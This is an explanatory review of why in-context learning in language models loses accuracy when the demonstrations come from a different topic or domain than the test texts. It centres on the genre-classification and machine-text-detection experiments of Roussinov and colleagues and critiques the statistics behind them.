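# Why in-context learning loses accuracy across domains, and whether surface features are the cause

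## In-context learning, domains and surface features

In-context learning means putting a few labelled examples of a task into a large language model's prompt so that the model can follow them to label a new text. The method became prominent in 2020 with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and spread because it needs very little labelled data and no further training. However, the model often gets fewer answers right when the examples come from one subject, such as travel, and the new text comes from another, such as history. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) note in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* that researchers often attribute this loss to surface features, meaning that the model follows something like the topic words in the examples and misses the properties that define the task. That explanation needs its own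 evidence, because a loss can have other causes and papers report quite different measurements as an out-of-domain loss.

### Prediction from a prompt

The labelled examples in the prompt are called demonstrations. Ordinary training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, but in-context learning does not. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, write the prediction as a conditional probability, p(y | x, D), where x is the new text, y is a possible label and D is the set of demonstrations. The model's answer is the label with the highest probability. If the model and x stay the same, changing the demonstrations can affect the prediction only through D.

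Here is an invented prompt for a small genre task:

```
Label each text as Review or News.

Text: We stayed two nights and loved the breakfast, but I
could hear the street from our room.
Label: Review

Text: The finance ministry said on Tuesday that it would
raise fuel duty in April.
Label: News

Text: I took the harbour tour on my birthday and would
happily go again.
Label: Review

Text: Parliament voted by 212 to 190 to delay the pension
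bill.
Label: News

Text: I found the minister's memoir slow in the middle, but
the chapters on the budget are superb.
Label:
```

Whatever the model writes after the last "Label:" is its answer. A "five-shot" prompt contains five demonstrations, while a "zero-shot" prompt contains only the instruction and the test text. These terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. The paper also shows that a model can do a lot without demonstrations. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with a few.

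Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before the answer. Either the demonstrations contain worked reasoning, or the prompt adds a line such as "Let's think step by step". *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the second, zero-shot form. Roussinov and colleagues use a two-stage version to classify genre. The model first writes down criteria that separate the classes in the demonstrations, then applies them to the test text.

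### What changes between domains

A domain is a body of text that differs from others in topic or source while the task stays the same. The demonstrations come from a source domain, S, and the test texts from a target domain, T. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, write the shift between them as P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x), meaning that the two domains have different distributions of texts. In the simplest case, only this distribution changes, and the rule from text to label, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a text that counts as a review in a travel collection would also count as a review in a history collection. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes it as a common assumption in research on generalisation.

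The rule linking texts to labels can also change, and then the demonstrations are wrong for the target, however similar their texts are. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this posterior drift in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, and show it in a real set of sentences whose annotators disagree on about 40% of the sentiment labels. They asked a model to predict one annotator's ratings at a time, and retrieved the sentences most similar to each test sentence as demonstrations. This worked very well when the demonstrations' ratings came from the same annotator. As they mixed in more ratings from other people, the error rose steadily, until retrieval did worse than a few randomly chosen ratings from that annotator. A larger model did not remove the problem.

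For tasks with two labels, Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound that makes the contrast exact:

excess error on the target ≤ ε + (λ/κ) × excess error on the source

Excess error means error above that of the best possible rule. ε caps the share of target texts for which the source labels are an unreliable guide, and κ measures how clearly the source labels favour the right answer on the remaining texts. λ limits how far the two domains differ in how often each kind of text occurs. Under pure covariate shift ε is zero, so a method that does well on the source also does well on the target, up to the factor λ. If the rule changes, any method given only source examples will have an excess error of at least ε/2 on some pairs of domains, however many examples it has.

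The theorem allows for a loss of accuracy when the topic changes, even if the rule stays the same. It suggests a change of topic is harmless only when there are many demonstrations and λ is finite, which requires the source to contain texts of every kind that occurs in the target. Travel demonstrations for a history test almost inevitably break that requirement, and five demonstrations are far from a large sample.

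Studies also differ in what they count as a domain. Roussinov and colleagues use the word for a topic, such as sport or politics. They point out that other authors separate domains by how datasets were collected or labelled, so that book reviews and film reviews become two domains of one sentiment task. Liu and colleagues treat whole benchmarks as domains, including school arithmetic and formal logic puzzles. This is a looser use of the word, because moving between these benchmarks changes the kind of answer as well as the kind of text.

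### Surface features and shortcuts

In the prompt above, both reviews are about travel and both news items are about politics. The classes also differ in style and purpose. The reviews give a personal verdict on something the writer tried, while the news items report an event. A model could therefore label all four examples correctly by topic ("travel means Review") or by purpose ("a verdict means Review"). The last text gives a verdict on a politician's book, so the topic rule labels it News and the purpose rule labels it Review, which is correct. The topic rule would make the opposite error on a report that an airline will close its Lisbon route, labeling it Review instead of News.

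Here, topic is a surface feature, a property of the text that may match the labels in the demonstrations but does not define the task. Purpose is a domain-independent attribute because it determines the label whatever the text is about. The rule "travel means Review" is a shortcut that works on the demonstrations but fails when the topic no longer matches the label.

Both reviews contain the word "I" and neither news item does, so the rule "I means Review" also fits the demonstrations. This rule labels the memoir correctly but would fail on a war correspondent's first-person dispatch or an impersonal product test. A correct answer on a new topic therefore shows that the model did not depend on topic alone, but not that it used purpose.

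The general idea is older than in-context learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. The stars in the training pictures were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to use location, whereas people would use shape. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location, so only a test that separated the two could show which one the network used. Shape was the "intended" rule only in the sense that people wanted the network to use it.

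That case concerns rules that a network learns in training. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) examined shortcuts in the prompt, where an experimenter can plant a cue in the demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish "acquired" shortcuts, which the model picks up from the demonstrations, from "instinctive" ones, which are preferences it brings from training, such as favoring a common label name over a rare one. Their list of acquired shortcuts includes particular words, broader concepts (cities in the negative examples, countries in the positive ones), word overlap between two sentences, the position of the answer and the style of the writing. The surface-feature explanation attributes the loss across domains to acquired shortcuts. A preference for one label name can also lower accuracy, but it would be present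 whatever domain the demonstrations came from.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that this literature uses its terms loosely. The survey also rejects the idea that a correlation's strength determines whether it is spurious. In the prompt above, for example, topic matches label in every demonstration but is still the wrong basis for choosing the label.

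### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Honda and Oka use "out of distribution" for test data that someone has adversarially shifted away from the demonstrations. Other authors use it for data far from what the model saw in training. A text can be out of distribution in one sense but not the other. For example, an encyclopaedia paragraph on the Punic Wars is far from a set of travel demonstrations, but any large model has seen thousands like it in training. Customer messages full of one company's private codes may be unlike anything in the training data but closely match demonstrations from the same company.

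Researchers who study distance from the training data often train their own small models so that they know exactly what the training data contains. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on some families of mathematical functions and gave it demonstrations of others. The model behaved as if it were fitting a function from the families it was trained on. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) gradually moved the test tasks away from the training tasks, and the error grew with the distance.

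A model may know a task but find the wording of the instruction unfamiliar. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user of Indian English who writes "revert" for "reply", a word that a model knows mostly from code, where it means "undo". In the paper's theory, demonstrations can outweigh one odd instruction because each new demonstration adds evidence about the task, while the instruction's influence stays constant. This result depends on assumptions about how the model treats wording it never saw paired with the task.

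For commercial models, distance from the training data is hard to determine. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that developers often do not disclose this data. Training also has several stages, so a coding request in an unusual format may be ordinary for one stage and strange for the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust simply because the benchmark resembles its training data. Experimenters can control distance from the demonstrations, which is the distance that matters for the question of travel examples and history texts.

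### Three comparisons that papers report as a loss

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had the models label sentences as positive or negative. The test sentences came in ordinary English and in a Shakespearean version produced by a paraphrasing program, and the eight demonstrations were in one style or the other. GPT-3.5 scored 67.7% on the Shakespearean sentences with demonstrations in ordinary English. This is a large loss, a small loss or a gain, depending on which of the paper's other scores it is compared with.

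| Comparison for the Shakespearean test set with ordinary demonstrations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Against the same test set with Shakespearean demonstrations | loss of 6.5 points | loss of 1.0 |
| Against the ordinary test set with ordinary demonstrations | loss of 23.0 | loss of 9.1 |
| Against the same test set with no demonstrations | gain of 3.1 | gain of 3.6 |

Comparing an ordinary test set with a shifted one gives the largest difference but is the least informative about demonstrations. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 24.1 points between the two test sets even without demonstrations, so most of the 23-point difference must come from the sentences themselves. The paraphrasing method also had a large effect. GPT-3.5 scored 80.1% zero-shot on Shakespearean sentences produced by a more cautious setting of the same program, against 64.6% on those from the freer setting. Some of the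 freer paraphrases may have lost the sentiment they were meant to keep.

Honda and Oka report a comparison of this type for GPT-4o. Given eight demonstrations from QQP, a set of question pairs, the model judged whether two texts mean the same thing. It scored 83.7% on QQP and 65.2% on PAWS, a deliberately difficult set whose pairs share most of their words whether or not they agree in meaning. Without a run that uses PAWS demonstrations, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the mismatched demonstrations and how much from PAWS being hard.

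Comparing accuracy with zero-shot shows whether it is better to leave out demonstrations from another domain when no others are available. Researchers call it negative transfer when demonstrations lower accuracy below the zero-shot level. Liu and colleagues measure cross-domain demonstrations this way and find negative transfer more often in small models than in large ones. However, the comparison mixes the effect of the domain with the effect of having demonstrations at all. In another experiment in *DecodingTrust*, on multiple-choice questions about the news, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped slightly, from 73.5% zero-shot to 72.1%, even when the demonstrations were also news questions.

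In that experiment, GPT-4 scored 77.4% with no demonstrations and 74.7% with five exam questions about machine learning as demonstrations. The whole decline came from refusals rather than wrong answers. GPT-4 refused 19.4% of the questions with the machine-learning demonstrations, against 14.7% with none, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 90.8% to 92.7%. Demonstrations from news, the matching domain, raised its score to 84.4%, so the machine-learning demonstrations were nearly ten points worse than matched ones and under three points worse than none.

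Isolating the effect of a domain mismatch requires keeping the same test items and changing only the demonstrations. The test texts are then equally hard in both runs and the number of demonstrations is the same, so the difference in accuracy reflects where the demonstrations came from. The out-of-domain gap is accuracy with demonstrations from the test domain minus accuracy with demonstrations from another domain. For GPT-3.5 on Shakespearean text, the gap was 6.5 points, but this figure is rough because it comes from three trials whose results varied by two or three points. The gap also doesn't show why demonstrations from the test domain help. They might steer the model away from a shortcut, or just show it the vocabulary of the test texts.

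The two sets of demonstrations also have to differ only in domain. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the texts in the demonstrations with random sentences from an outside corpus and kept the same set of labels. Accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points for most of the models, and in one case it was lower than with no demonstrations. But a random sentence paired with a label doesn't illustrate the task, so the replacement changed more than the domain. Roussinov and colleagues avoid this problem by using genuine examples of each genre in both sets and choosing them by topic.

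## Measuring the loss when only the topic of the examples changes

To measure the effect of topic, an experimenter has to change the topic while keeping the genre fixed, which requires knowing both for every text. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, built a large collection for this purpose. They used it mainly to test small language models they had trained on the texts, but also tried it on ChatGPT. Roussinov and colleagues then ran the comparison on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in a study published in conference proceedings in January 2025.

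### Sorting 1.7 million texts by genre and topic

Roussinov and Sharoff took each genre from a single source that contains little else, so nobody read the texts to label them. They call this "natural genre annotation". The sources also tend to cover different topics.

| Genre | Source | Texts | Topics the source favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Hyperpartisan news articles | 126,755 | international politics, life questions |
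| Instruction | StackExchange | 127,472 | nature, engineering |
| News | Giga News newswire | 16,389 | markets, international politics |
| Personal | Blog posts | 16,432 | everyday life |
| Information | Wikipedia | 97,575 | entertainment, sport, history |
| Review | Amazon product reviews | 1,302,495 | entertainment, religion, arts |

The topics come from a statistical topic model, which learns from a large body of text which words tend to occur together. Roussinov and Sharoff trained theirs on ukWac, a crawl of 2.3 million British web pages. The model has a vector ρ for each word and a vector α for each topic, and the probability of word w in topic t is

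p(w | t) = exp(ρ_w · α_t) / Σ_v exp(ρ_v · α_t)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The most probable words for travel, for example, include "hotel", "room" and "holiday". They settled on 25 topics by maximising the product of two measures: how strongly the top words of a topic go together, and how few top words the topics share. One of the 25 is not a subject at all. Its top words are months and years left over from the clean-up of web pages.

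The trained model scores every text in the collection on every topic. For a test on entertainment, the experimenters take the texts with the highest entertainment scores in each genre and use some as test texts and others as on-topic demonstrations. The off-topic demonstrations are texts of the same genres with the lowest entertainment scores. Both sets of demonstrations contain the same number of texts per genre, and the test texts do not change, so the difference in accuracy is the out-of-domain gap. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* calls this gap the "target drop", and uses "source drop" for a comparison with accuracy in the domain that the demonstrations came from.

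Each text is a window of 1,000 characters from a random place in the document, because the start can reveal the genre. A StackExchange page, for instance, always opens with a question. Roussinov and Sharoff also removed numbers and punctuation to hide differences between the sources. Human raters could still do the task, scoring 93% on a sample of 100 documents per genre.

Even so, each genre has only one source, so anything that identifies the source also identifies the genre. Roussinov and colleagues acknowledge that cues such as formatting may make the task easier than with hand-labelled texts, and that a model may be using those cues instead of genre. Such cues should help whatever the topic of the demonstrations, so they cast more doubt on the accuracy scores than on the gap between them.

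### Small models trained on the texts

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019, far smaller than GPT-3, that users normally adapt to a task by further training. Roussinov and Sharoff trained both to recognise all six genres, using 30, 100 or 1,000 documents per genre, and tested them on 300 documents per genre. The scores are F1, averaged over the 25 topics. F1 combines the share of a genre's texts that the model identifies with the share of its predictions for that genre that are correct.

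| Training documents per genre | RoBERTa on-topic | RoBERTa off-topic | Gap | BERT on-topic | BERT off-topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 24.9 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 29.8 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 29.3 |
| 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 16.1 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 16.3 |

RoBERTa did about as well with 30 on-topic documents per genre as with 1,000 off-topic ones. According to the paper's text, the average at the largest size drops by around 20 points, from 86.4 to 66.8. In its results table, the drop is about 16 points, from 90.0 to 73.8. The figures above come from the table.

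Training changed these models' weights, so their accuracy losses do not measure in-context learning. The losses do show that the collection can produce a large accuracy gap in a model given no demonstrations in its prompt.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In March and April 2023, Roussinov and Sharoff drew 72 random combinations of a topic and a pair of genres and typed a prompt for each into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Each prompt contained five texts of each genre, labeled Class 1 and Class 2. They asked the model to list at least three criteria that separate the classes, apply each to a new text, and combine the results into a decision. Accuracy was 83% when the example texts were on the same topic as the new text and 42% when they were not. They estimated human accuracy on the same task at 88%.

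An accuracy of 42% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, but the shortfall may be bad luck. If each prompt tested a single text, as the printed example does, 42% is about 30 correct answers out of 72, and random guessing would do that badly or worse about one time in ten. The result suggests that ChatGPT learned little or nothing useful from the off-topic demonstrations, but it isn't firm evidence that they pushed the model towards the wrong class.

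Roussinov and Sharoff read the responses and noticed that ChatGPT's reasoning went wrong more often with off-topic demonstrations. It applied criteria other than the ones it had listed, applied a criterion incorrectly, or swapped the two classes when it combined the results. Because a swap turns a sound analysis into a wrong answer, off-topic demonstrations could have brought accuracy below 50% by causing enough swaps. A swap is an error in keeping track of the classes and need not involve any surface feature.

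They also saw criteria that depended on topic, such as "Class 1 texts provided are about musicians and their careers". These appeared with both kinds of demonstrations but were more prominent with off-topic ones, as the surface-feature explanation predicts. Other criteria looked useful for genre in both conditions, such as whether a text's tone is neutral or expressive. The authors describe these observations as informal and give no counts, so we cannot tell how many errors came from topical criteria and how many from swaps.

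### Six models and two tasks

Roussinov and colleagues used automated access to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and four Claude models instead of the chat window. For each of the 25 topics, they drew a pair of genres at random and had the model sort ten test texts, five of each genre, in one prompt with five demonstrations per genre. The basic prompt again asked the model for criteria first. Prompts that forbade topical criteria recovered part of the lost accuracy.

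As in 2023, the prompt called the genres Class 1 and Class 2 and did not describe them. The experiment was meant to test what a model can infer from examples, and a word like "review" would have let the model draw on what it already knew about reviews. The basic prompt therefore never states that the task concerns genre.

Their printed example, for a test on entertainment, shows how demonstrations can be ambiguous. The first demonstration of Class 1 is a review of a Bill Bryson book about hiking, and the first of Class 2 is a blogger's account of a small boy who has hurt his arm. The distinction could be between reviews and personal stories, which is correct, or between books and family life. The test text is a review of a Bob Marley album, which is about neither books nor family. With these two demonstrations alone, sorting by subject would be a reasonable reading of the task, though the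 experimenters consider it a shortcut.

For the other task, telling human-written from machine-written text, they had to make the data. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet on-topic and off-topic texts from the collection and asked it for new ones "on the same topic and in the same style". They used only arguments, news and reviews, because the model refused to imitate adult content in some of the blog posts, and its imitations of encyclopaedia articles and instructions were structured so differently that anyone could spot them. They used the first 1,000 characters of each original rather than a random window.

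Each topic again had ten test texts and five demonstrations per class, and the classes were unnamed. The basic prompt for this task asked only for a list of answers, without criteria or explanations. The two tasks therefore differ both in what the model has to recognise and in whether it reasons in writing, so comparing their gaps cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

Claude 3 Sonnet also served as a judge. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B could not reliably recognise its own output.

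The same weakness in Claude 3 Sonnet would lower its scores with both kinds of demonstrations, so it would affect the scores more than the gap between them.

### Results with the basic prompt

The table gives the percentage of test texts that each model classified correctly. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did only the genre task.

| Task and model | On-topic demonstrations | Off-topic demonstrations | Gap |
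|---|---|---|---|
| **Genre** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 21.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 13.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 10.4 |
| **Machine-written text** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 65.2 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6 | 73.2 | 14.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.2 | 68.4 | 8.8 |
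| GPT-3.5 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 0.0 |

Accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons. GPT-4o was the best of the six models at classifying genre with on-topic demonstrations, but fourth with off-topic ones. GPT-3.5 showed no gap on machine-written text, but it did poorly in both conditions. Its accuracy of 64.8% was less than 15 points above guessing, which left little room for a drop.

Roussinov and colleagues also trained BERT on the same five off-topic examples per class. It scored 64.4% at classifying genre, level with Claude 3 Sonnet and above GPT-3.5. It scored 62.0% at detecting machine-written text, below all four of the larger models.

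Two further checks tested GPT-4o on genre classification with off-topic demonstrations. Accuracy was 59.2% with one demonstration per class, and rose to 63.4%, 66.0%, 68.1% and 68.8% with two, three, four and five. The fifth demonstration added less than a point, so a sixth or seventh would probably not have closed a gap of more than 20 points. With three rewordings of the basic prompt, written by GPT-4o, the scores stayed between 67.6% and 68.4%, so the result does not depend on one particular wording.

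### How precise the figures are

Every score in the table rests on 250 judgments, ten for each of 25 topics. If the judgments were independent, the standard error of an accuracy of 70% would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 250) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of nearly six points either way. A gap contains the error of two scores. If those errors are independent as well, the interval for GPT-4o on genre runs from about 15 to 28 points, and the interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 2 to 16. GPT-3.5's gap of zero on machine-written text could conceal a true gap of about eight points in either direction.

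Roussinov and colleagues used McNemar's test, which suits two runs on the same texts. It counts the texts that a model got right in one run and wrong in the other, and checks whether one run accounts for more of these errors than expected by chance. Every gap except GPT-3.5's on machine-written text was significant at the 5% level.

However, these calculations treat the judgments as independent, and ten of them share each prompt. If the model picks a bad criterion or swaps the classes, it may get most of the ten wrong. A correlation of r between judgments in the same prompt multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 9r). The paper does not report r, but a modest value of 0.2 would raise the standard error from 2.9 points to 4.8. If the ten judgments were always all right or all wrong, it would be 9.2. The figure of 2.9 is therefore best read as a minimum.

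GPT-4o's loss on genre is large enough to remain after a correction of this size. Each loss of 8.8 points is much less certain on its own. Nearly all the models lost accuracy, which strengthens the evidence, but they used the same collection and topics, so their results do not count as ten separate experiments. There is also too little data to rank the models by gap size, except perhaps to say that GPT-4o's gap on genre was larger than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

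### Distance and a topic shortcut change together

The comparison shows that off-topic demonstrations lower accuracy. The reason is less clear because the two sets of demonstrations differ in more than their distance from the test texts.

Suppose the test is on entertainment and the genres are reviews and news. The on-topic demonstrations are then reviews of albums and films, and news items about music and film. Both classes share a topic, so a model has to tell them apart by something else. The off-topic demonstrations only have to be far from entertainment. The reviews may well be of religious books and the news items about oil prices, since the Amazon reviews lean towards religion and the newswire towards markets. A model could then fit every demonstration with the rule "religion means Class 1, markets means Class 2".

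Off-topic demonstrations are therefore further from the test domain than on-topic ones, and they may also give the model a topic shortcut. The surface-feature explanation depends on that shortcut, but distance alone could lower accuracy. For example, people review albums and religious books in different terms, so a model that correctly looks for the reviewer's verdict may fail to recognise it.

Neither study reports how well topic predicted class across its off-topic demonstrations, although the topic scores would be enough to calculate this. It is therefore unknown how often those demonstrations offered a topic shortcut. The Bryson example had one, at least in the printed texts. But in the example prompt from the ChatGPT trial, the off-topic demonstrations for both classes are about sport (an encyclopaedia entry on a darts player and a report of a football match), so topic does not separate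 them.

A topic shortcut might do the most harm where the test topic belongs mainly to one genre, as the arts do to reviews. RoBERTa's results by topic offer a rough check of this. With 1,000 training documents per genre, RoBERTa lost an average of 19 points on the eleven topics that the sources favour and 15 points on the other fourteen. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the variation between topics, where losses ranged from 2 points on geography to 34 on software.

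The task with machine-written texts is more informative because Claude 3 Sonnet kept to the topic of each original. The human and machine-written demonstrations should therefore cover much the same topics, whether on-topic or off-topic, which makes a topic shortcut unlikely. GPT-4o still lost 17.6 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku 14.4, which suggests that distance can cause a substantial loss without a topic shortcut. However, the paper does not say whether the machine-written demonstrations in a prompt imitated the human texts in the same prompt, so with five texts per class the topics could differ by chance. Some other surface feature, such as length or a favourite phrase, could also have misled the models.

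Research on trained detectors supports the same reading. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a test of a detector on topic domains absent from its training data, with the set of text generators unchanged. The detector rated 60% of the human-written texts at least 95% likely to be machine-written.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, matched human texts with AI-written counterparts and kept each matched group together in the analysis, so recognising a topic could not explain the results. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data improved its judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but inverted them on chat messages. Apparently, a difference between human and AI writing that holds in news can be reversed in chat, so accuracy can also fall below chance without a topic shortcut. Both results come from training, but in-context learning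 may behave differently.

### The run that would separate them

One more set of demonstrations would help greatly in separating the effect of topic distance from that of the shortcut. For a test on entertainment, the set could contain five reviews and five news items, all about health. Health is far from the test topic, but because both classes share it, the model cannot use topic to tell them apart.

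| Demonstrations | Distance from test topic | Topic separates the classes | GPT-4o accuracy on genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the test topic | Near | No | 90.4 |
| All on one other topic | Far | No | Not tested |
| Any texts far from the test topic | Far | Sometimes | 68.8 |
| A different far topic for each class | Far | Yes | Not tested |

If GPT-4o scored 88% with the health demonstrations, distance would account for little of its 21.6-point loss, and the topic shortcut would be the leading possible explanation for the rest. If it scored 71%, distance would account for nearly all of the loss.

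The experiment in the last row would measure the shortcut at full strength. An experimenter could pair health reviews with travel news, then travel reviews with health news, and average the results. Each topic would then appear equally often in both classes across the two runs, and the distance from entertainment would stay about the same as in runs that use only health or only travel. Some topics, such as law, would have to be left out because the collection has few texts on them outside the news. Cost is not an obstacle, since Roussinov and colleagues put the total for their model access at about 200 dollars.

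Genuine texts have an advantage over generated ones here because they don't depend on a model's ability to keep the style while changing the topic. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the effects of content and style on a classifier that matches abstracts to their authors. When generated abstracts kept the content but lost the author's style, accuracy fell by 22.2 points to 31.0%, still far above chance, so the classifier must also have used content. When the style instructions stayed the same but the content changed, accuracy fell to chance or below. The classifier may have depended on familiar content, or the generating models may have failed to carry the style over to a new topic. Using human reviews of health books rules out the second explanation, because no model has to generate them.

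### Models from 2025 and 2026

The six models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no published rerun on newer ones. The closest recent studies differ in essential parts of their design. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, tested GPT-5 and other models on genre, but their prompts described the genres and gave no demonstrations. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* used demonstrations from other domains with the newer open models Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but on reasoning problems and in comparison with zero-shot prompts.

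*C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of machine-written text, reports that language models mostly fail with no examples or background and do much better with context from the relevant domain. This fits the idea that information about the test domain helps, but it does not measure how much accuracy drops when the demonstrations come from a different domain.

Newer models may hardly need demonstrations for this task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models directly whether a person or an AI had written a text. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, which correctly identified all the fully human texts in the sample and 96.5% of the fully AI-written ones. In a rerun, a model this good could lose accuracy only if off-topic demonstrations labelled Class 1 and Class 2 kept it from inferring that the task was to classify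 texts by authorship. Genre classification would be a better test, because the same demonstrations can support several sensible ways of sorting the texts, and even a more capable model must infer which one the experimenter meant.

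## Results on other tasks: when examples from another domain hurt and when they help

The genre experiments kept the test texts the same and changed only the demonstrations. Few studies of other tasks do this. Most move a model to a harder test set or compare demonstrations from another domain with a zero-shot prompt, and their results range from large losses to large gains. How general the loss looks depends heavily on which comparison a study makes.

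### Test sets selected for difficulty

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark that measures how well language models perform when the data changes. For each of five tasks, it pairs one large source dataset with three test sets from elsewhere.

| Task | Source dataset | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | Sentences meant to fool a model, tweets, film reviews |
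| Toxicity | Online public comments | Adversarially altered comments, hateful tweets, machine-written text about minorities |
| Inference (does one text follow from another?) | Sentence pairs from ten kinds of writing and speech | Adversarial pairs, contracts, machine-written pairs |
| Naming entities such as people and places | Wikipedia | Reuters news, legal text, social media |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Questions on Wikipedia | Adversarial questions, CNN news, quiz questions |

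The test sets in BOSS were chosen partly because models fail on them. For sentiment, T5-large, a fairly small language model, was trained on the Amazon reviews and tested on six other datasets. It scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews and 89.3% on Yelp reviews, but 75.2% on film reviews, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, the set of sentences meant to fool a model. BOSS includes the film reviews, the tweets and DynaSent, but not Yelp.

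Differences in content do not explain these losses well. On the paper's similarity scale, where a dataset scores 100 against itself, DynaSent is closer to the Amazon reviews (57.3) than Yelp is (49.2). But T5-large scored 42 points lower on DynaSent than on Yelp, most likely because DynaSent is hard. BOSS focuses on the drop from a source test set to a shifted one, so its results combine a change of domain with an increase in difficulty.

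In the best-known finding from BOSS, small models fine-tuned on plenty of source data (that is, trained further on labelled examples) did better than large language models on the source test sets. On the shifted test sets, large models with in-context learning did better. This result ranks two methods on the same test items, so it is not one of the three comparisons that papers report as a loss. In-context learning could still lose a lot of accuracy across domains, provided that fine-tuning loses more. Yuan and colleagues also note that the effect of in-context learning on generalisation varied from model to model.

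Researchers could use the benchmark for a cleaner test by holding the test set fixed and varying the demonstrations. The code that Yuan and colleagues released as *ood nlp* allows this because it has a zero-shot setting and two settings with demonstrations, "in-context" and "ood-in-context".

Later work on BOSS has mostly been about which source examples to use as demonstrations. *Toward Robust In-Context Learning* (Xu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on four of the tasks with demonstrations from the source dataset only. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averaged 56.0% on sentiment, 59.5% on toxicity and 38.7% on inference. Guessing would give about 33%, 50% and 33%. The paper has no run with demonstrations from the test domain, so it is unclear how much the domain mismatch contributed to these low scores.

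Choosing the source examples most similar to each test text, instead of choosing them at random, did not reliably improve accuracy. On the machine-written toxic texts, it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 65.7% to 51.0%, which is close to guessing.

### Fine-tuning and in-context learning at equal size

The BOSS finding compares small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones, so the advantage of in-context learning might come from size alone. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed this difference by applying both methods to the same open model, OPT, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each method 16 labelled examples and drew ten different samples of examples for each condition. For the inference task, the examples came from an ordinary dataset, either RTE or MNLI, and the shifted test was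 HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words.

With examples from RTE, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on HANS by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 11 points at 13 billion. At 30 billion, in-context learning was 2 points ahead. With examples from MNLI, fine-tuning led by 9 and 8 points at the two smaller sizes, and the methods tied at 30 billion. In-context learning looks much better when its model is far larger than the fine-tuned one. The 30-billion-parameter model with RTE examples in its prompt scored 11 points higher on HANS than a fine-tuned model with 125 million parameters.

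Mosbach and colleagues also compared accuracy on the source dataset with accuracy on HANS. For the largest model with RTE demonstrations, the two mostly overlapped. With MNLI demonstrations, only four of the ten samples gave good accuracy on HANS, although average accuracy on MNLI itself was 71.4%. A study using a single sample could therefore have found either a severe loss or none.

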